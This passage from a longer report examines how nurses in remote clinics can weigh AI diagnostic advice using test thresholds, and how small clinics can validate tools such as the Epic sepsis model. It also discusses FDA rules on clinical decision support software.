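| Bedside test, then treat if positive | 10.7 | 40.8 |
| Flight for the test, then treat if positive | −3.3 | 26.8 |

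When the drug is on site, treating without the distant test is better at both probabilities. No probability would justify flying a patient out for this test alone, because the test can at most spare a well person the 10 units of harm from an unnecessary treatment, and the flight does 15 units of harm.

At 47%, even the bedside test does slightly worse than treating at once. A negative result would still leave a 9% chance of disease, almost exactly the point where treatment becomes worthwhile, so it hardly helps her decide. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* makes the general point that a test is useful only if its result is likely to influence what the clinician does.

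If the drug were more dangerous, so that treating a well person did 50 units of harm instead of 10, flying for the test would be the best choice when the chance of disease is between about 21% and 55%. Below that range the nurse should do nothing, and above it she should treat at once. The flight would then be worthwhile for the patient with a 47% chance of disease, even though the nurse already has the drug.

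On an ice-bound station, a flight isn't an option, so the medic has to choose between treating, testing with what she has, and watching the patient.

### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that the follow-up test's mistakes are independent of the tool's. In the village, the tool flagged 16 ill people and 98 well ones. Under that assumption, the test will be positive for about 14 of the ill and 10 of the well, so about 60% of those with two positive results will have the disease.

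But suppose the tool flagged many of the 98 because of old scars on their chest X-rays, and the follow-up is a second reading of the same X-rays. If the scars cause the second reader to misread half of the 98, 49 well people will have two positive results, and only 23% of those with two positives will have the disease. A sputum test for TB should be more independent because it detects the bacterium rather than a shadow on an X-ray. Asking the same language model whether its advice was right is probably one of the least independent checks.

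If the tool is badly calibrated for local patients, the nurse may also put patients on flights that do more harm than good.

The benefit of treatment may also vary with the probability of disease, a case that *The threshold model revisited* considers. For example, patients whose disease is easiest to recognise may have had it longest, and treatment may help them less.

Delay also reduces the benefit of treatment. If the next flight is in three days and treatment will be worth 60 by then instead of 100, the threshold for flying rises from 17.6% to 29%. Less of the benefit is lost if the patient can start treatment while waiting.

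A more basic objection is that nobody can measure B, H and C precisely. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that there is no consensus on how to set even the simpler threshold for treating without a test. That threshold also depends on how much weight each clinician and patient gives to the risks.

But some of the numbers matter much more than others. In the flight example, doubling the harm of unnecessary treatment raises the threshold only from 17.6% to 18.5%, while doubling the burden of the flight raises it to 34%. The nurse mainly needs a rough idea of how the burden of the journey compares with the benefit of treatment. She could ask herself how many patients like this one she would fly out to find one who needs the hospital. If her answer is five or six, her threshold is a little under 20%.

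### Waiting and examining again

The calculation so far leaves out waiting a few hours and looking at the patient again, which clinicians routinely do. The researchers who tested the abdominal pain program for submarines expected corpsmen to do this before requesting a helicopter.

Suppose that 80% of patients with the disease get worse by morning, as do 20% of those without it. Treatment is available only at the hospital. The nurse keeps the patient overnight and arranges a flight only if the patient gets worse. The delay reduces the benefit of treatment from 100 to 95.

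For patients with a 14% chance of disease, this plan is worth 5.1 units on average, while flying everyone immediately is worth −3.3. About 28 in 100 would fly, and 39% of those would have the disease. For patients with a 47% chance, waiting is worth 24.8 and flying immediately 26.8, so the nurse should probably not wait.

The main danger is a disease that causes serious harm overnight. In the 14% example, waiting is still better than doing nothing unless the delay loses more than about half the benefit of treatment, which it might with meningitis or a bleeding ulcer. Some patients also seem to improve just before they get much worse, as when an appendix hurts less for a while after it bursts.

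The threshold for treating can also change while the nurse waits. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that it shifts as the patient improves or deteriorates, because withholding treatment does more harm when the patient is severely ill. If the child becomes drowsy, the nurse has two reasons to act, because serious disease is more likely and further delay is more dangerous.

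A tool that recommends waiting should give the clinician a plan for the wait. "Observe overnight" is much less useful than "count breaths every two hours, and call for transfer if the rate passes 50 or the child stops drinking".

### Advice to leave something out

In the bedside example, a well patient loses an average of 2 units from an unnecessary test, half from the test itself and half from the chance of a false alarm. An ill patient loses 89 units if the test is skipped. Advice to skip it is therefore right only if fewer than about one in 45 patients in this situation have the disease.

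A patient the tool doesn't flag may still have a risk above the threshold for testing. In the village, where 2% of patients had the disease, only 4 of the 886 unflagged patients (0.5%) were ill, so the nurse can safely skip the bedside test for them. Where 10% had the disease, 20 of the 830 patients the same tool didn't flag (2.4%) were ill. That is just above the threshold, so even unflagged patients there should have the test.

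Mistakes of this kind are also harder to notice, because a skipped test produces no result for anyone to read.

Language models seem to make this kind of mistake often. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) adapted 100 cases across ten specialties from real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care. They listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take in these cases, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, rated how much good or harm each action would do and how much harm leaving it out would do. Software then compared language models' advice with these ratings.

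Wu and colleagues found that the models' advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. They also estimated that doing nothing for any patient could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases. Every model did better than that, which matters for patients who would otherwise wait months for a specialist. Systems that search medical articles or guidelines before answering had the lowest error rates.

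The scoring was strict in that the software often counted an omission when a model implied an action without stating it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. The percentages also describe what could happen if someone followed the advice exactly, not what happened to patients. But a health worker with little training may well follow it exactly, and is less likely than a doctor to fill in a step that the model only implied.

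All the models also did worse when the researchers changed case details that shouldn't have affected the advice. A nurse might therefore get a different list of tests if she mentions an unrelated old illness.

The same study included a randomised experiment with 101 US generalist doctors. Each wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources, two with OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4, and two with any resources they liked. Their plans scored higher when they had access to AI, but still lower than those of many AI systems working alone. The doctors often left out good suggestions the model had made. When they used it, they sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case.

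Wu and colleagues calculate that if the doctors had adopted everything the model suggested, they would have scored higher than either their own plans or the model's advice did. Adopting every suggestion looks better on this benchmark than it would in a remote clinic. The specialists rated only medical harm to the patient, so a plan lost few points for including a test that was expensive or far away but not harmful. Most of the specialists also worked at academic hospitals, where a long list of tests is easier to carry out.

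### How cheap tests add up

Even if each cheap test a tool suggests is worth doing on its own, a nurse has reason not to accept them all, because false alarms accumulate. If a healthy person has ten tests, each with 95% specificity and independent errors, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%. With twenty tests, it is about 64%.

The burden of a test includes what the clinic will do about a positive result, so a false alarm on even a simple test can be burdensome. Suppose a positive bedside test means the patient has to fly to the hospital for treatment. The flight adds 15 units to the harm of a false alarm and subtracts 15 from the benefit of finding a real case, so the threshold for the bedside test doubles from 2.2% to 4.4%.

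Doctors use the word "cascade" for the further tests and treatment that follow an unexpected finding. In *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings*, Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues (2019) surveyed 376 US internists about cascades that began with findings unrelated to the reason for the test. Almost all had seen such a cascade, and most had seen one lead to an invasive test (77%), an emergency department visit (55%) or a hospital admission (51%).

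About 59% of the doctors had seen a cascade uncover a cancer. But at least once a month, 31% saw a cascade that found nothing important, compared with 15% who saw a useful one. Most (87%) said cascades had harmed their patients, usually through anxiety, the burden of treatment or cost. About 16% reported physical harm.

These figures come from doctors' memories, and fewer than half of those invited took part. The survey also doesn't show what share of tests start a cascade, so nobody can put its figures directly into the threshold formula.

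Rural doctors were more likely than urban doctors to say that cascades had caused them anxiety, frustration or wasted time in the past year (89% compared with 64%). Only 39 respondents were rural, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. A gap would make sense, though, if rural doctors had to arrange more of the follow-up themselves.

A tool that comments on every patient could start many more cascades than a doctor who orders tests one at a time. In Kano, for instance, the language model's advice led health workers to plan extra anaemia and urine tests that found very few cases.

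Two-thirds of the doctors Ganguli and colleagues surveyed thought it would help if test reports recommended the next step. A decision tool could give this advice earlier, by explaining what to do about a mildly abnormal result when it recommends the test. If the advice is to repeat the test in a month, the nurse can tell the patient so before anyone worries.

### Can the tool weigh the burden itself?

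Researchers have begun to train and evaluate language models that order tests one at a time and pay a price for each. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a game. The player sees a few sentences about the patient and can ask questions, order tests or give a diagnosis. A second model holds the full case and reveals only what the player asks for.

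The Microsoft researchers also built a system in which one model plays a panel of five doctors. One doctor argues against the leading diagnosis, and another objects to expensive tests that would add little.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 generalist doctors | 20% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 79% | $7,850 |
| o3 as a panel, with a budget | 80% | $2,396 |

The doctors saw only the 56 newest cases and weren't allowed to look anything up, so the comparison is unfair to them. Comparing o3 alone with o3 as a panel is more informative. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. o3 alone suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong after spending $3,431. The panel asked whether the patient had swallowed any sanitiser, which would cost almost nothing to ask in a remote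 clinic too. It then confirmed this with a blood test, and spent $795 in total.

The game differs from a remote clinic in ways that matter for the thresholds. It included no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure false alarms. Its prices came from a US health system and left out travel and delay. Every test was available because the second model made up a plausible result for any test the real patient never had.

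Penalties during training can also lower the cost of the tests a model requests. In *CDPR*, Peng, Cai and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small model for correct diagnoses and deducted points for each test, for its cost, and for requesting unavailable tests. Across three sets of patient records, the model was right 47% of the time and its tests cost $24 per patient, compared with 45% and $50 for GPT-5.4. But on records from a partner hospital, which the small model hadn't trained on, it was right only 30% of the time, compared with 37% for GPT-5.4. The small model may therefore save money at some hospitals by missing diagnoses.

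The penalty for unavailable tests is the most relevant part for a remote clinic. Without it, the model requested 4.9 tests per patient instead of 2.1. In this experiment, though, a test counted as available if it appeared in the patient's hospital record, so the model was partly learning which tests hospital doctors order. A clinic would want to define availability by its own stock of test kits, which Peng and colleagues didn't try.

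Better accuracy doesn't always require spending more on tests. *MedAction* (2026) reports a model that was right in 70% of 100 hard cases and ordered about $1,011 of tests per case, while OpenAI's older o3-mini was right in 62% and ordered about $1,162. The dollar figures are based on US government fees, which are a poor guide to what a test costs in a remote setting.

*Pandora's Regret* (2026) shows that, under a simple model of testing burden, it is best to test first for the disease with the highest ratio of probability to burden. Suppose disease X has a 40% chance and a test with a burden of 20, and disease Y has a 10% chance and a test with a burden of 1. The ratios are 2 and 10, so the nurse should test for Y first, although X is four times as likely. But the model ignores danger and delay. If X could kill the patient tonight, the nurse should deal with X first.

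*Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (2025) describes a method that recommends a test only if the result is expected to change the model's probability estimates significantly, and it counts invasiveness, expense and delay against a test. This is close to the threshold approach, but a test can change the estimates without changing the plan. If a nurse will treat for pneumonia at any probability above 10%, a test that might raise it from 60% to 90% or lower it to 30% is informative but won't change the patient's treatment.

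More test results can make a model's diagnosis worse. Wu and Rus (2026), in *Safe to Stop?*, studied a small language model on records of 1,834 emergency department patients with abdominal pain. In the test group of 367 patients, the model's diagnosis was wrong 28.3% of the time when it had the initial information, including the history, and 34.3% of the time when it also had all the available test results. The extra errors may have come from the length of the records or from the many tests with no recorded result.

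Wu and Rus added a program that estimated when the model was likely to be wrong, then let it answer, order another test or pass the patient to a person. The model answered for 79% of patients and was wrong for 17% of those, using an average of 0.7 tests. When the model itself chose when to stop, it answered for everyone, was wrong for 31% and used an average of 1.5 tests. Part of the improvement comes from handing over the harder patients, which doesn't help a nurse who works alone. The researchers had also seen the answers during earlier work, and the version with these results met its safety target in only 6 of 20 repeat analyses. They present the findings as a reason for a new study and don't treat them as evidence that the method is safe.

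None of these systems accounts for local transport limits, such as a plane that comes only on Thursdays, so for now the clinician has to judge the local burden of each test herself.

### Matching the check to the stakes

A check takes time, so it should prevent more harm than it costs. Its value is roughly:

value of a check = chance that the advice is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × loss if nobody notices

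Suppose 5% of a tool's recommendations of each kind are wrong, and a careful second examination catches half of those mistakes. An unnecessary bedside test does a well patient 2 units of harm, so checking that advice prevents 0.05 units on average. An unnecessary flight does 16 units of harm, so checking prevents 0.4. Wrongly sending an ill patient home without the test does 89, so checking prevents 2.2. If the nurse's time for the examination is valued at 0.3 units, she should do it before the flight and before sending the patient home, but not before the bedside test.

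The table turns this into a rough scale that also accounts for delay and changes to the plan. The scale is based on the arithmetic, and no trial supports it.

| Advice from the tool | What to check before following it |
|---|---|
| Do a cheap, safe test with a quick result | Would a positive and a negative result lead to different plans? |
| Send a sample away and wait for days | The same, and also whether the result will arrive in time to matter and what to do until then |
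| Send the patient on a long journey, or do a risky procedure | Re-examine the patient, confirm the findings the tool relied on, and compare the plan with treating now or waiting. Ask a specialist if there is time |
| Skip a test, send the patient home or stop watching | Look for signs of the most dangerous illnesses that fit the complaint, and arrange when and how someone will see the patient again |

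The nurse should skip a test, even a free one, if its result would not change the plan. She should first be sure that it wouldn't, because saying a test wouldn't change anything is advice to skip it.

How closely a clinician needs to check also depends on how easily she can reverse the decision. A patient who lives across the street can return in an hour if he gets worse, so sending him home by mistake may do little harm. One who lives a day's walk away and has no phone needs a much more careful examination before he leaves. Similarly, she can check less before taking a blood sample, which is easy to repeat, than before an operation.

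In an emergency, checking the recommendation first can cause a dangerous delay. If a tool recommends urgent transfer for a woman who may have obstructed labour, the midwife should call for the vehicle and then examine her again while it is on its way, because cancelling the vehicle does far less harm than calling it an hour too late.

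## How can a small clinic tell whether a tool works on its own patients?

A tool that works well in one place may do badly in another. A clinic can test for this through local validation, checking the tool's accuracy with its own patients, equipment and staff. Small clinics see too few cases of any one serious disease to measure accuracy precisely, but many could catch a very bad tool within a year or so. They can learn much more by pooling results with similar clinics.

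### Why accuracy changes between places

How often a tool's flags are right depends on how common the condition is among the clinic's patients. The TB trial in Lesotho and South Africa and the tests of GPT-4o in African and South Asian languages showed that equipment and language can also affect how well a tool works.

Differences in record-keeping are easier to overlook. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a model at nine US hospitals. Their software treated a patient with no entry for oxygen as breathing ordinary air. That is sensible where nurses always record oxygen, but in a clinic where they often forget, a patient on oxygen could get too low a risk score.

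The signs of a disease can vary between departments, even within one hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* reports that 95% of the measurements studied were statistically linked with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 38% were in intensive care. Some of this gap may come from differences in patient numbers, because links are harder to detect in a small group. Lactate, a blood test that a remote clinic may not have, was the only measurement linked with sepsis in all nine departments.

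Developers also have less data on rural patients. Brown and Davis (2025), in *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, warn that models built on data from city patients may leave out exposures that matter only in the countryside. But *Validation of a prediction model for postpartum hospital use in geographic contexts* found that a model for women who had recently given birth was only slightly worse in rural areas at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

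A small clinic often cannot tell whether a tool works on its Indigenous patients. Dutta and colleagues reported results for American Indian, Alaska Native, Pacific Islander and multiracial patients as one group, which had only 36 sepsis cases. The model could be much less accurate for one of these peoples, and the results would not show it.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can damage the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells medical record software to hospitals, released a model that automatically scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

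Researchers usually judge such models by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of 0.63 for the same model across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

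Epic's sepsis prediction model sent alerts for 18% of Michigan Medicine's patients but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, according to NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

*Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's IHPI, explains the gap. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset from when a clinician ordered treatment or tests. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. A score that rises after the doctor orders antibiotics looks accurate but comes too late to help. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers,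 said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and the two teams had defined sepsis differently. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results at other hospitals also varied widely, with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model that health systems can train on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. It did better than the first version in all four, but results still varied among them.

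| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of a reliable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The model isn't reliable in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before they had one (last row of the table). If Michigan's excluded cases count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all cases there instead of 60%. A clinic that sends its blood samples away could catch an even smaller share.

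The model did better in the two systems that included community or safety-net hospitals than in the two big referral centres, perhaps because sepsis that begins before admission is easier to detect. That is encouraging for small hospitals, but the study counted sepsis only in patients who had received cultures and antibiotics. If nobody recognised or treated a patient's sepsis, the model's failure to flag it didn't count as a miss.

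The closest evidence for remote places comes from Dutta and colleagues, who studied nine hospitals, including two "critical access" hospitals, a US category for small hospitals far from any other. Sepsis occurred in 0.9% of visits to those two, compared with 3.9% at the academic hospitals. The model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, was about the same in both settings (0.89 and 0.88). Its predictive value averaged over all cut-offs was only half as high at the critical access hospitals (0.12, compared with 0.25), so its flags were right less often where sepsis was rarer.

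An independent rural hospital might not do as well, because these two belonged to a large system that had trained the model on about 250,000 of its own visits. Across all nine hospitals, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the researchers used only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, which can be an early sign that a clinician suspects sepsis. That drop matters for a nurse working alone, who most needs a warning before she suspects sepsis. The AUC didn't fall when the researchers used only scores from before orders for antibiotics or blood cultures.

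### How often do rural hospitals check?

US hospitals outside cities are less likely than urban ones to check their predictive models on their own data. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports a national survey of hospitals. The first row of the table covers all hospitals that answered. The other rows cover only hospitals with predictive models and show how many had checked most or all of those models on their own data in 2024.

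| | Rural | Urban | Independent | Part of a larger system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use predictive models | 56% | 81% | 37% | 86% |
| Checked accuracy | 60% | 75% | 41% | 76% |
| Checked for bias between groups of patients | 50% | 61% | 31% | 62% |
| Monitored the models after introducing them | 51% | 62% | 38% | 62% |

Whether a hospital is independent seems to matter more than where it is, probably because a larger system can pay for analysts. The survey relied on hospitals' own answers, about half of those invited took part, and it didn't measure how thorough the checks were.

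Small hospitals seem keener on newer tools, which may be harder to check. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that critical access hospitals in a 2025 survey were 8.2 percentage points less likely than otherwise similar hospitals to use predictive models, but about as likely to use generative AI, such as language models.

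A rural clinic is also unlikely to find a published test from a place like its own. Brown and Davis found only 26 studies of AI in rural US healthcare from 2010 to April 2025. Fourteen concerned predictive models, only one of which was tested outside the place where it was built. None of the 26 studied generative AI. Research on older people is just as scarce. *Representation of Rural Older Adults in AI for Health Research* (Shiroma and Miller, 2025) found 23 papers, of which seven dealt only with rural people and nearly half came from China. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Rural Spine Care* (Soin, Odonkor and colleagues, 2026) lists tools for back problems, none of them validated outside the setting where they were developed.

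### What twenty cases can show

If 20 of a village clinic's 1,000 patients have a disease in one year and the tool flags 16 of them, its measured sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. The tool could be missing almost half of cases or very few.

The clinic learns about false alarms much faster because it has far more healthy patients. The tool left 882 of 980 healthy patients unflagged, a specificity of 90% with an interval of about 88% to 92%. So after a year, the staff know fairly well how many healthy people the tool will wrongly flag, but not how many ill people it will miss.

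Twenty cases are still enough to expose a very bad tool. For example, a clinic testing a developer's claim of 80% sensitivity could decide in advance to reject the tool if it finds 12 or fewer of the first 20 cases.

| True sensitivity | Chance that the clinic rejects the tool |
|---|---|
| 80% | 3% |
| 60% | 58% |
| 33% | Over 99% |

The last row gives the sensitivity of the first Epic model at Michigan. A test this small would almost certainly have detected sensitivity that low, but a tool with 60% sensitivity would still pass about 40% of the time.

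### A silent trial

In a silent trial, the tool runs on real patients, but the people treating them don't see its output. Dutta and colleagues ran one for five and a half months. Their software calculated and stored a score for every adult in the hospital every 15 minutes. In a clinic with paper records, a second person could enter each patient's findings into the tool after the nurse finishes treatment.

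Results are harder to trust once staff can see the alerts. Wong and colleagues' 2026 study couldn't use a silent trial because the hospitals already relied on sepsis alerts. The researchers used orders for cultures and antibiotics to decide who had sepsis, but an alert might have led a doctor to place those orders. An alert could therefore have been counted as correct even if the patient didn't have sepsis.

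Patients go without the tool's help during the trial, which is a loss if the tool is good. A clinic can save time by first running the tool on old records or stored images from patients whose diagnosis is now known. Five years of chest X-rays might include 100 people with confirmed TB. But this doesn't test whether today's staff will produce usable images. The clinic should count unreadable images and missing scores as failures, or it will overestimate how many cases the tool finds, as with the eye photographs in Thailand.

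### Pooling results with other clinics

If five similar clinics each have 20 cases and the tool finds 80 of the 100, the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%. The clinics can combine their results without sharing patient records, which Huang and colleagues say are often kept in separate systems at rural hospitals. Each of the four health systems in the 2026 Epic study analysed its own data and shared only the results.

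The clinics have to agree on what counts as a case. The two critical access hospitals had 102, 31 or 19 cases of sepsis, depending on which of three official definitions Dutta and colleagues used.

A pooled figure can also hide a clinic where the tool works badly. Suppose the tool finds 17 of 20 cases at each of four clinics and 12 of 20 at a fifth, for a pooled sensitivity of 80%. The fifth clinic's result could be bad luck. If the true sensitivity were 80% everywhere, at least one of the five clinics would have a result that low about 15% of the time. The fifth clinic should check its eight missed cases for a common cause, such as an old X-ray machine, before it rejects the tool or attributes the result to chance.

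### Finding the patients the tool missed

Reviewing only the flagged patients is easier, because there are fewer of them and the tool has already listed them, but it can't show how many ill patients the tool missed. In the village, the staff would find that 16 of the 114 flagged patients had the disease whether the tool had missed 4 ill patients or 40.

Checking a random sample of unflagged patients can reveal missed cases, but a small sample is weak evidence when the disease is rare. Four of the village's 886 unflagged patients were ill. If the clinic examines 100 of them at random, there is a 62% chance that it finds none of the four. If it finds none, the tool could still plausibly have missed as many as 25 people, which would make its sensitivity 39%.

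Working backwards from known cases is more efficient. Every few months, the clinic can ask the hospital which of its patients turned out to have the disease, add any deaths and emergency transfers, and check whether the tool had flagged each one. This finds only the missed cases that somebody later diagnosed, so examining a few unflagged patients is also worthwhile.

The clinic should review every missed case in detail, which takes little time if there are only four a year. One case can reveal a problem that affects many others, such as a blank field in the record or a local word for a symptom that the software doesn't recognise.

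### Correcting the probabilities

If a tool ranks patients well but gives probabilities that are too high or too low, a clinic may be able to correct the probabilities without retraining the tool. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* describes a model for Dutch primary care. At one teaching hospital, the model ranked patients well, with an AUC of 0.80, but 1.4 times as many patients had sepsis as it predicted.

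When the base rate is the only thing that has changed, the correction is:

corrected odds = stated odds × (local odds of disease ÷ odds of disease where the developers tuned the tool)

If the developers tuned the tool at a base rate of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) and the village's base rate is 2% (odds of 1 to 49), the clinic can correct the tool's stated odds by multiplying them by 9/49, or 0.18. For example, a stated probability of 47% is equivalent to odds of 0.89. Multiplying by 0.18 gives odds of 0.16, or a corrected probability of 14%.

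A base rate calculated from only 20 cases is uncertain. It could be anywhere from about 1.2% to 3.1%, so the corrected probability could be from 9% to 20%. This is imprecise but much better than 47%. The correction can't improve how well a tool ranks patients, though, and at a second Dutch hospital the sepsis model's AUC was only 0.70.

### Testing again after an update

An update to the tool can make all these results out of date. Dutta and colleagues checked their model's accuracy every week and found no decline, but a clinic that sees one case every two or three weeks has too few to do this. Instead, it can keep a set of 50 to 100 old cases with known diagnoses and run each new version on them before using it.

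Testing both versions on the same patients lets the clinic detect a difference with fewer cases. If the new version misses five cases that the old one caught, and catches none that the old one missed, the chance of that happening with two equally good versions is only about 3%. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so the clinic should run each case several times.

A clinic can test an update before switching to it only if the supplier announces updates and lets the clinic keep the old version during the test. The clinic should negotiate both terms before signing a contract. It should also repeat the test when it buys a new X-ray machine or changes its record forms.

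### Cloud tools, local tools and outages

A cloud tool runs on a company's servers and needs a connection for every answer, while a local tool runs on the clinic's own phone, tablet or laptop. A local tool doesn't change until someone installs a new version, so the clinic's test results stay valid longer.

The main drawback of local language models is their size. A model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers it learns during training) takes up about 4 gigabytes when each parameter is compressed to half a byte. That fits on many laptops, but the largest models need servers.

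Direct comparisons of cloud and local models in remote clinics seem to be lacking, but Peng and colleagues' work on ordering tests suggests what a smaller model might lose. Their small model did about as well as GPT-5.4 overall, but was right seven percentage points less often at a hospital whose records it hadn't trained on. So a small model may need local validation even more than a large one. These tests used hospital records, so they didn't measure how fast a small model would answer on a nurse's laptop.

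Running locally helps tools that read images more than tools that read text. At 1 megabit per second, a 10-megabyte chest X-ray takes 80 seconds to upload, while a page of notes takes well under a second.

Reliability also affects the choice between a cloud tool and a local one. Suppose the cloud tool flags 80% of cases when it is connected and the local one flags 70% all the time. The cloud tool finds more cases overall only if the connection works more than 87.5% of the time (70 ÷ 80). This assumes outages happen at random, but a storm that cuts the connection may also ground the plane, so the clinic could lose its tool just when it can't transfer patients. The clinic could switch to the local tool during outages, but then it would have two tools to validate.

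Any clinic that relies on a tool needs a plan for working without it. The screen should show clearly when the tool is down, and paper copies of the main protocols and forms should be within reach. Staff can list the patients they see during an outage and enter their details into the tool afterwards, in case someone needs to come back. Practising for half a day each month with the tool switched off would show whether the plan works and help the nurses keep up their skills.

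### Federal money for rural AI

Most of these checks cost little, but someone has to do them, and rural clinics are short of staff. In the US, money could come from the Rural Health Transformation Program, a five-year, $50 billion federal fund. Congress created it in 2025 to help rural areas cope with coming cuts to Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes.

States plan to spend part of the money on AI, according to KFF Health News' *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution*. Many want software for paperwork, such as notes and billing. Some also want decision support. Mississippi, for example, wants predictive algorithms to guide emergency medics' triage and treatment decisions.

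The federal agency in charge told KFF Health News that it has no reporting requirements specific to AI, though it is preparing a form for states to report their overall progress and outcomes. Many states' applications mention tracking only how widely clinics adopt the tools. Texas will require organisations to track cost savings. Connecticut will track how often AI-powered monitoring devices give accurate alerts. Connecticut's measure is more useful, but like reviewing only flagged patients, it leaves out everyone the devices miss.

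Huang and colleagues want states to require independent tests of whether a tool suits rural areas before Medicaid pays for it. Several states already plan to fund groups that will help rural facilities choose or monitor AI tools. Such a group could also collect clinics' counts of the cases a tool found and missed. Fifty clinics like the one in the village would together have 1,000 cases a year, enough to measure a tool's sensitivity to within about 2.5 percentage points.

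## Who answers for the decision when tool and clinician disagree?

Suppose a tool recommends flying a patient to hospital and the nurse decides against it, or she follows the advice and it turns out to be wrong. Either way, she will usually have to answer for the decision, because she made it. US law also relies heavily on her judgement, because it lets companies sell some decision tools without review by the device regulator on the condition that clinicians can check the advice themselves. A generalist with no specialist to ask may find it hard to check specialist advice.

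### The four criteria in US law

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include a lot of medical software. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition of a device. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on this exclusion, the software has to meet all four of these criteria:

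1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an ECG machine.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she need not rely primarily on it when she decides about a patient.

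The first criterion concerns the kind of data the software uses. A single laboratory glucose result counts as medical information, but a series of readings from a continuous glucose monitor counts as a pattern. A tool can therefore use a breathing rate and a blood oxygen level that a nurse measured once and typed in. But if it analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings to warn that a patient is getting worse, FDA treats it as a device. A program that helps a nurse monitor a patient overnight could easily count as a device for this reason.

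The third criterion depends on the user. FDA counts as a healthcare professional anyone whom a state or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified to provide care, including nurses and physician assistants. Software that advises patients or their carers is a device. So the same program could avoid regulation as a device if the company sells it for nurses, but not if it sells it for uncertified volunteers at the same clinic.

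### What changed in January 2026

FDA revised its guidance in January 2026. Guidance isn't binding, but companies can use it to judge when FDA is likely to act against them. The biggest change concerns tools that give a single recommendation.

FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, treated a tool that gave one answer instead of a list of options as a device. The law firm Covington points out that developers seemed to need a list even when only one option made sense. FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules ("enforcement discretion") if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

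Single-recommendation tools still fail the third criterion, as Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) explain in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. FDA has only chosen not to regulate them. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, from the law firm Cooley, says instead that such software can now fall outside the device definition altogether, but the wording of the guidance supports Gonzalez and Newberger. A clinic that organises its work around such a tool therefore depends on a policy that FDA could withdraw without any change in the law.

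Covington adds that FDA doesn't explain how to decide when only one option is "clinically appropriate". This matters at a remote clinic, which might have one suitable antibiotic for a child with pneumonia where a hospital pharmacy has six. A tool that recommends the one in stock would serve the nurse better, but FDA's exception applies when only one option is appropriate, not when only one is available.

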